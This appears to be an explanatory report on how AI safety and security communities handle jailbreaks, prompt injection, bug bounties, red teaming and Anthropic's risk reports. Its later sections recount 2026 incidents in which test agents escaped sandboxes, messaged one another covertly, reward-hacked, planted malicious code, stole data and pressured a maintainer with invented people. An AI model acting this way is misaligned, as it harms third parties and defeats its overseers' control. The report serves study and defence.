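Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, cited the change as one of the ways Anthropic's conduct contradicted its warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the new policy was necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology and a delay to its Mythos model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. In April, Anthropic had said that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

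Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down and for laws that would limit the pace.

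The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give something up for safety when no binding rule requires it. But the company can end the pause at any time, and halting general release reduces the risk of misuse more than the risk of misalignment. According to Anthropic's policy, the near-term danger of sabotage comes mostly from models that AI companies use internally.

### Frameworks from the security industry

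Most companies that use language models don't train them, so they have little use for a threshold on automated research. Their security staff are more likely to consult lists and catalogues written by other security professionals.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, first listed the ten main risks of language-model applications in 2023. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 edition. Most of the other entries, such as leaked private data, poisoned training data and compromised suppliers, are also familiar to security engineers.

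OWASP's entry on "excessive agency" covers applications that give a model too many tools, permissions or chances to act without approval. It applies whatever the cause of the model's malfunction, including an attacker or a poor model. OWASP therefore includes misbehaviour without an attacker, but treats it as a fault in the application around the model. This advice would have been useful before the PocketOS deletion, though it doesn't explain why the agent broke its rules.

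OWASP moved closer to alignment when it began to cover agents. Its guide of February 2025 names "misaligned and deceptive behaviors" as a threat, and its top ten for agents, published that December, ends with "rogue agents". In one example, an agent told to reduce cloud costs deletes the backups. OWASP calls this reward hacking, as an alignment researcher would.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on its older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks. For each stage of an attack, analysts record the adversary's goal, such as getting in or stealing data, and the technique used. The format helps defenders compare incidents, but it is designed for incidents that involve an adversary. Some of the same techniques could describe a model that uses someone else's access token to finish a task, even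 though no one involved has an attacker's aim.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, started an "AI Safety Initiative" in December 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Despite the name, its first focus was the security of generative AI, and an early publication set out companies' core security responsibilities. Its 2024 list of threats consists mainly of manipulation, theft and weak suppliers, but it also includes "model failure", which can happen without an attacker. The alliance treats model failure as a reliability problem and doesn't ask whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

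The alliance may have chosen the name to claim authority over the field, but the name may equally reflect the common use of "safety" for anything that makes AI less dangerous. The difference matters to customers because a firm could follow the alliance's advice carefully and never test whether its agent behaves differently when it detects no monitoring.

### What makes the risk low?

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models is low. Its misalignment part makes eight claims, which draw on different kinds of work. The claim that the models probably lack strong covert abilities depends on testing what they can do. The claims that known misalignment would do little harm and that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely rely on alignment research, including experiments with models that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned.

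Anthropic then argues that its defences would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. These defences include monitoring, code review, sandboxes (closed environments where a model can act without reaching other systems) and protection of the model's weights. Much of this is security engineering. Anthropic is less confident about the worst case, in which hidden misalignment affects everything a model does. In that case, it considers its defences only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

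In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the evaluation group METR tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk was low in July 2026. But they thought the main reason was the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

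The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. This arrangement is more likely to soften criticism than exaggerate it, so the critical findings are probably sincere.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic partly because of the limits of the model's abilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. It found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence showed that the model couldn't automate research.

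If METR is right, the risk was rated low mainly because of what the models can't yet do, so neither alignment researchers nor security engineers can take most of the credit. The people who measure the models' abilities didn't lower the risk, but they have the strongest claim to have shown that it was low. Ability still depends partly on security, because better monitoring can leave a model unable to sabotage something unnoticed.

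An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also goes out of date, as Buhl and colleagues warned about safety cases in 2024. In November 2026, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this statement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that its current models had met the threshold.

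Anthropic's policy allows for much of what METR found. Under it, the case against sabotage may at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations", but more evidence will be necessary as the risk becomes harder to rule out. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) explained that the policy had so far applied mainly to misuse by people, and presented its own account of misalignment as practice for later obligations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, noted that Anthropic has since raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company expects to keep meeting its standard but offers no guarantee, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

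Anthropic has also begun to give some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. METR agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced this arrangement, and METR's reviewers expect different terms next time.

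## Who is responsible for jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming?

METR examines Anthropic's models by agreement with the company. Most outsiders who find something wrong with a model have no such agreement and have to guess which team will want their report. What they call the problem matters a lot, because companies pay for some reports of prompt injection and reject most reports of jailbreaks.

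### Whose instructions does the attack break?

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection", and complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using it for jailbreaks. In his distinction, jailbreaking gets around the safety filters in the model itself, while prompt injection attacks an application that uses a model, by mixing untrusted text with the developer's trusted instructions. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, reproduces this distinction.

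If a developer trains a chatbot not to insult people and a user gets it to write a rude limerick about the user's own cooking, the user has jailbroken it. This breaks the developer's rule, but the user gets what they wanted and nobody is harmed. In a serious case, the user wants help with a weapon, and the people at risk are strangers who have never used the chatbot.

In an example of prompt injection, a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel has hidden an instruction on its web page to rank it first. An assistant that follows the instruction works against the traveller, who may pay for a worse room and never find out why.

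Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap a little. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions has injected a prompt by Willison's definition, even though the chatbot did what its user asked. An attacker can also hide a jailbreak in a web page.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs it as an instruction. Security engineers had dealt with SQL injection for decades, so they could already explain prompt injection. Their experience helps less with jailbreaks, because the user may have a valid account and see nobody else's data. The problem is the model's answer, which looks more like a matter for the people who train the model. Qi and colleagues disagree because they count any broken guardrail as a security failure.

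### What happens to a report

Computer security has a routine for handling flaws that outsiders find. Suppose many companies use the same photo-sharing program, and a researcher discovers that anyone can open a stranger's album by changing a number in the web address.

1. The researcher tells the program's maker privately and allows time for a repair. This is coordinated disclosure.
2. The maker's staff repeat the steps, confirm the flaw and rate its severity.
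3. If other makers' products share the flaw, a coordinator can bring them together. The response centre at Carnegie Mellon, now called CERT/CC, has done this since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*.
4. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, software makers, researchers and bounty providers can all receive this authority.
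5. The maker releases a patch, and the details become public.
6. If the maker runs a bug bounty, it pays the researcher, usually more for a more severe flaw.

Several of these steps are harder when the flaw is in a model's behaviour. Staff can confirm the flaw in the photo program by trying it once, but a model may refuse a request 19 times and comply on the twentieth. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that models lack distinct exploited and unexploited states. Customers often can't see which version of a model they are using, and the developer may have changed it before anyone checks the report.

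OpenAI's safety programme rewards a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This makes attacks quick to check, because staff testing an attack that works half the time have a 97% chance of seeing it succeed within five attempts. If the attack works only one time in 20, they need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. But an attacker who sends that weaker attack to 1,000 people's assistants can expect about 50 successes, so the rule excludes some attacks that would work well at scale.

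A CVE number also has to be attached to a product. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) imagined giving CVE numbers to flaws in machine learning. They used CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability as something that lets a person violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". The photo program's rule that albums are private is clearly such a policy, but a ban on rude limericks is less clearly one.

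NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks, not models. It sorts most proposed CVEs for models into three groups. The first describes flaws in the software around the model, which NVIDIA agrees should get CVE numbers. The second describes tampered weights or poisoned data, which it would track by other means. The third describes statistical behaviour such as bias or memorised data, which it says application designers must allow for. According to CVE Board minutes, the CVE Program's own working group on AI has expressed a similar view, that most issues arise in the applications of models.

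NVIDIA's position would spare model developers some embarrassing entries, but NVIDIA's own software could still receive them, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the position. It also works well for some attacks. For example, a flaw in the coding tool Cursor let a prompt injection run any program on a user's computer. Cursor's maker could patch the tool itself, without needing a better-behaved model.

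The weakness of this settlement is that it gives responsibility to companies that can't retrain the model. They can limit what the model has access to but have little control over its output. They are also less prepared than model providers to handle reports of problems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that 48% of model providers addressed AI in their disclosure policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors.

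The number of AI flaws in the CVE list depends on what counts as an AI flaw. Longpre and colleagues mention only two related to machine learning. They must be using a narrow definition, because NVIDIA cites CVEs for TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, as an ordinary example.

Patching is the hardest step to reproduce for a model. If software fails to check who owns an album, a programmer can correct the faulty line of code, but training a model to resist one jailbreak often leaves similar ones open, and the developer has no equivalent line to inspect afterwards.

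### What four companies will pay for

In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) added categories for AI flaws to the company's existing severity scale, and Google (2023) published criteria for flaws in AI products two months later. But in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers.

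Companies then started to pay for jailbreaks on a small scale. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many topics. It raised the maximum to $25,000 the next year, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked applicants for a single prompt that would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. These programmes admitted only selected people and focused on weapons.

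The public programmes have different rules. The table summarises OpenAI (2026), the policy Anthropic published in May 2026, Microsoft's current classification, and press accounts of the programme Google launched in October 2025.

| | Treats as a security flaw | Handles separately | Excludes from public rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Access to data or features beyond a user's permissions | Prompt injection that hijacks someone's agent, and other harmful acts by agents, in a safety programme | Jailbreaks, with occasional private programmes for serious ones |
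| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements by a model), through a separate email address | The same three, in this programme |
| Google | Attacks that make an AI product act harmfully or leak data | Harmful content, through other reporting channels | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, and prompt injection with no further effect |
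| Microsoft | Prompt injection that exposes another user's data or acts in their name; theft of a model | Harmful or biased content, which it may investigate but doesn't rate for severity | Extracting an application's hidden instructions, which it doesn't consider a vulnerability |

Reports seem to conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed it among the exclusions, while OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* described two prompt injections that qualify. One makes a home assistant unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Most likely, Google pays for the harmful result, such as the unlocked door or stolen email, and not for the injection itself. Two of Google's security managers admitted that the scope of its earlier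 rewards had not always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Microsoft also grades prompt injection by its consequences. It rates an attack that steals another user's data "critical" if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and "important" if the victim must first click on something. As of December 2024, an injection that affected only the attacker typically earned nothing under the Microsoft Copilot bounty rules.

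Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a security vulnerability, while OpenAI treats the same injection as a safety issue, though OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. Even a good definition of prompt injection doesn't determine who handles it.

OpenAI's safety programme also accepts reports of an agent doing something harmful without an attacker, if the harm is plausible and material. An agent that deleted a customer's backups to finish a task could apparently qualify. None of the other public rules comes as close to paying for reports of misalignment, and Google's rules exclude misalignment by name.

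Safety reports may earn less than security reports. OpenAI's safety programme opened with a maximum reward of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. By November 2026, an exceptional security report to OpenAI could earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The difference could reflect the damage serious security flaws can do, but it also gives skilled outsiders a good reason to look for security flaws first.

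### Why they refuse the rest

Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no public channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among the policies that listed particular flaws, acceptance varied widely.

| Flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
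| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies accept reports most readily when the flaw threatens their own property or their customers' data.

Companies gave several reasons for refusing. Eight said that some reports showed no real impact, and seven said that the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned flaws that nobody could reproduce reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

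The argument about a user's own session is convincing for a rude limerick but not for weapons, where the victims are other people. Companies evidently know this, because they run private programmes for such cases. Those programmes also weaken the argument that jailbreaks don't suit bounties because nobody can fix them. A more plausible reason for not offering public bounties is that almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something rude, so rewarding it would overwhelm staff with reports.

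Critics reply that the rules leave out the harms people encounter most. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The incident reports came mainly from the press, which is more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quiet data leak, so their true share may be lower. A company may also deal with these problems without mentioning them in its bounty policy.

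Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track the problems and share data with researchers, even if they don't pay for such reports. They also observe that vendors who call a flaw unfixable are admitting that they sell products they can never fully repair.

Abbott's theory is mainly about groups that compete for work, but these rules are mostly for turning work away. A security team that excludes jailbreaks is left with work it can finish, because it can confirm and fix the remaining flaws. Jailbreak reports then go to an email address, and outsiders can't tell how many people read them or what happens next. Other businesses have taken up the work. In October 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

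### What counts as red teaming?

Armies have long used a "red team" to play the enemy and test their own plans, and computer security borrowed the practice. A bank might ask a red team to reach its payroll records by any route, including a fake email or an unlocked side door, without warning the staff. The exercise shows which routes were open and whether the staff noticed and stopped the intruders.

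AI companies often use the term "red teaming" differently from security engineers. In their version, testers send a model many requests and record the harmful answers. Khlaaf objected to the name because nobody is on duty to detect the testers. A company could do well in this kind of test and still not know whether it would notice a real attack.

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent cases in the AI industry and the research literature. They found that people still disagreed about what red teaming meant and what role it could play in regulation. They accepted it as a useful "big-tent idea", but wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", a show of protection that doesn't protect anyone. They proposed a list of questions to help organisers plan and report their tests. They mostly criticised exaggerated claims for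 red teaming, and their review describes the field before AI agents were common.

Microsoft has used "red teaming" for a mixture of security and safety work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws eight lessons from the company's red team's work on more than 100 products. For each test, the team describes the system, the person it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the possible harm. That person may be a criminal or an ordinary user with no bad intentions. Including ordinary users departs from the military and security meaning of the term, which requires an enemy, and brings the work closer to a safety engineer's search for hazards.

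The findings also cover both security and safety. In one case the team found an outdated video-processing component with a well-known security flaw, which any security tester might have caught. In others it examined how a chatbot responded to someone in distress, and whether an image generator showed bosses as men by default. The team found that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, because simple methods often work, and that harms such as bias are hard to measure. It concluded that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. This is a company's account of its own work, based on cases it chose, so it can't show how much the tests missed.

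*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes most AI red teaming for looking for flaws in a single model and neglecting the people and systems around it. Dobbe makes nearly the same complaint about AI safety as a whole. The dispute is partly about what "red teaming" means, but the two kinds of test would also lead to different fixes. A company that failed a break-in exercise might train its guards or improve its alarms, whereas one that received a list of its model's bad answers would probably retrain the model.

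### Where should the findings go?

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* therefore recommends coordination centres where developers could subscribe to reports about their own models. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, had earlier proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to flaws in machine-learning models. A trial at the hacker conference DEF CON that year showed how this might account for randomness in a model's answers. Testers received a statement of a model's purpose and had to submit statistically valid evidence, not just one bad answer, that the model fell short of it. An independent panel settled disputes.

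Longpre and colleagues turned this idea into a reporting form called FLARE-AI, building on their 2025 paper about disclosing flaws. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues also found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors, so someone who found a flaw in five companies' models might have to fill in five forms.

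FLARE-AI lets a person send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The form has six required fields and begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. It includes the last question because even possessing such material may be a crime, so it directs people to the proper authorities.

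The project defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and adds only that safety engineers commonly use the first word and security professionals the second. Its broader term, "flaw", closely follows CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability but covers policies on safety and other undesirable effects as well as security. This makes a flaw report a boundary object, because a security team can read it as a vulnerability and a safety team can read it as a hazard without either changing its terminology.

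The form fills a real gap, but it can't make anyone act on the reports it delivers. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Some supporters also have a commercial interest. In Cohen and Sherrets' *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, HackerOne argued for extending vulnerability management to AI. It runs bounty programmes for other companies, so it would presumably gain customers if they agreed.

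The public databases have the same division as the bounty rules.

| | CVE list | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entry | A flaw in a particular product | A harm in which an AI system played a part |
| Main suppliers | Software makers, researchers and coordinators | News reports that volunteers and others submit |
| Main use | Telling users what to patch | Showing which harms recur |
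| Usually missing | A model's general tendencies, such as bias | Flaws and near misses that nobody has publicised |

Some problems, such as a jailbreak that nobody has yet used for harm, are not really incidents and would not get a CVE number under NVIDIA's approach. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a smaller public collection, is a closer fit because it accepts hazards as well as vulnerabilities.

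The incident in which a Claude model used someone else's access token is even harder to classify. It involved no attacker, caused no damage and revealed no single faulty line of code. The public knows about it because Anthropic chose to describe it in a system card, and another developer whose agents behaved the same way would have had to read that document to learn about the incident.

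## Were the AI agent break-ins of 2026 failures of security or of alignment?

The Claude model that used someone else's access token did no damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed more serious cases, in which agents under test had attacked the real systems of outside organisations. Nobody had told them to attack those organisations. In each case an agent went well beyond its task and no safeguard was strong enough to stop it, so both alignment researchers and security engineers could claim the problem as theirs.

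### What the agents did

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises have no solution of the intended kind. The agents worked in sandboxes, without internet access or permission to contact one another.

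The fullest account of how the agents behaved is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also used the service to reach the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

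The agents seem to have been looking for information about the automated scorer more than for answers. They already had a shortcut to the flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July agents had also taken control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

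Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents. In each, a Claude model was trying to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
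- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag. It came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked that, in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run it copied user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It went looking for the target, broke into unrelated organisations' systems, and stopped after it recognised a real company's name.
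- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target in January. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so did not work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

AISI's case differed because the institute had deliberately left internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

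The agents' motives hardly mattered to the victims at first, because they could replace stolen credentials without knowing whether a person or a program had taken them. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible.

### Separate inquiries for separate questions

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that people soon wanted to know how the agent had rationalised its behaviour, as well as how the intruders had got in. An alignment researcher would ask about the agent's rationalisation, but few breach investigators would think to.

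OpenAI split the outsiders' work between security and alignment. The security company CrowdStrike, which was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, helped validate the main findings and suggest improvements to technology and procedures. METR and Redwood studied the models' behaviour. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, has one chapter of lessons for security and another of lessons for alignment.

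METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. It also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could not run the internal model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, and it could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the omissions it points out.

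The agreed scope left out much of what a security investigator would want to know, including how far the intrusion had gone and how well the safeguards had worked. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern, which are obvious questions for an alignment researcher. OpenAI investigated these questions itself.

METR also had to rely on a model involved in the attack. Three people could not read so many long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The agents doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR did not catch any of them lying but was not confident that it would have.

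Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for its own incidents. The first agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from staff. AISI's security team discovered its problem by noticing unusual data leaving a test system. AISI initially kept the security and alignment inquiries in-house, but also planned a review by METR. It said it was analysing the case from "both a cybersecurity and an AI alignment perspective".

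### Anthropic's three verdicts

Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents twice in six weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. The models had received false information about their surroundings, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so Anthropic thought the models had "arguably reasonably" taken the real internet for a simulation. It conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package fell short of ideal behaviour.

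By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was describing the incidents as "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". Anthropic said the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that the models were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

On 9 September Anthropic published a full alignment assessment, in which it named the two faults as "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" and withdrew part of the July account. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have happened if the partner's environment had been cut off from the internet, as intended.

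Anthropic was right to revise its view publicly as results arrived, and the new verdict was less flattering to its product. But the company had an interest in each version. In the first, it mostly blamed a misconfigured test environment, though it said it would take responsibility. The last supported its argument for slowing AI development across the industry, which it makes explicitly in the assessment. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the company's motives.

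### Changing the evidence in front of a model

Most of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers take the transcript of an incident, cut it off shortly before a harmful action, change something the model has seen, and rerun the model from that point many times. If a false belief caused the action, correcting the belief should prevent it.

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's output clearly identified the system as real in only about 1% of cases. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about its situation during the incident stopped it from doing so.

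At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the researchers then added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with publishing about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. Anthropic took this as a sign of recklessness.

That reading is plausible but not certain. The researchers pooled runs from this point and an earlier one, and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17% of answers with the added evidence and 10% without it, but the error bars were wide and overlapped. The evidence may have led the model to mention the possibility without much changing what it believed, in which case the experiment never really corrected the false belief. A single line stating outright that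 the target was on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it still looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model interacted with its site, from 69% of runs to 67%. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Although the model responded to prohibitions, it hardly ever checked whether it had permission.

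The most encouraging news in July was that the internal research model had stopped its attack without prompting, which gave Anthropic some optimism. But when the company reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

These experiments have several limits. Each begins in the middle of a transcript, so a model may simply be continuing what it was already doing. In the longer reruns, another Claude model generates the computer's replies, and Claude models also graded many of the results. Anthropic studied only one transcript in depth for each of three models. It also tried to compare what the models wrote with what was going on inside them, but considered those results only weakly suggestive.

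### Replaying the whole scenario

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that models worked through from the beginning and could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
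| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 (newer) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The newer models are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but they did worse than several older models, including Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. On this test, Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than a step in a steady improvement. Newer models did better on some of Anthropic's other tests, such as one that tempted models to leave their sandbox.

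The percentages don't predict how often a model would do such things in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users set impossible hacking tasks. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they had written that the environment was fake, and this time they were right. A model that attacks a simulation it has recognised may not attack a real company, which is a problem for any test of this kind.

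AISI's case helps a little here, because AISI had intentionally given its agents access to the real internet. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the GitHub site it was using was probably real, but still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. In its incident report, AISI called the evidence mixed and could not yet say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

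### How the two communities read the incidents

In October, TIME reported that the AI safety and cybersecurity communities were clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe (Booth, 2026, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*). The disagreement over who decides is a dispute over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense.

Many security specialists thought that OpenAI had neglected ordinary precautions. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026), Jake Williams, who advises IANS's clients, called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI had not added enough monitoring after it learned of earlier misuse. IANS recommends treating agents like employees with privileged access and strictly limiting their outgoing traffic, in addition to the usual narrow permissions and short-lived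 credentials. The best argument for such controls is that a company can introduce them now, before researchers agree on what Mythos 5 believed.

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at Trail of Bits, made a modest version of the argument. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quotes him as saying that the incidents so far have "generally been security incidents". Dinaburg admitted that alignment looked much harder to work on than security, and suggested that better security might be an easier place to start.

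Security specialists did not agree on how new the threat was. OpenAI's security researchers spoke at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August, where Eric Wallace called the attack a "watershed moment for computer security", according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). This description also suited OpenAI, because a company looks less careless if the attack is unprecedented. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, who did not have that reason to excuse OpenAI, also thought that thousands of coordinated agents would eventually find a way through defences. HackerOne sells security services, however, and may benefit when companies fear a new kind of attacker. OpenAI may well have neglected basic precautions against an unusual kind of intruder.

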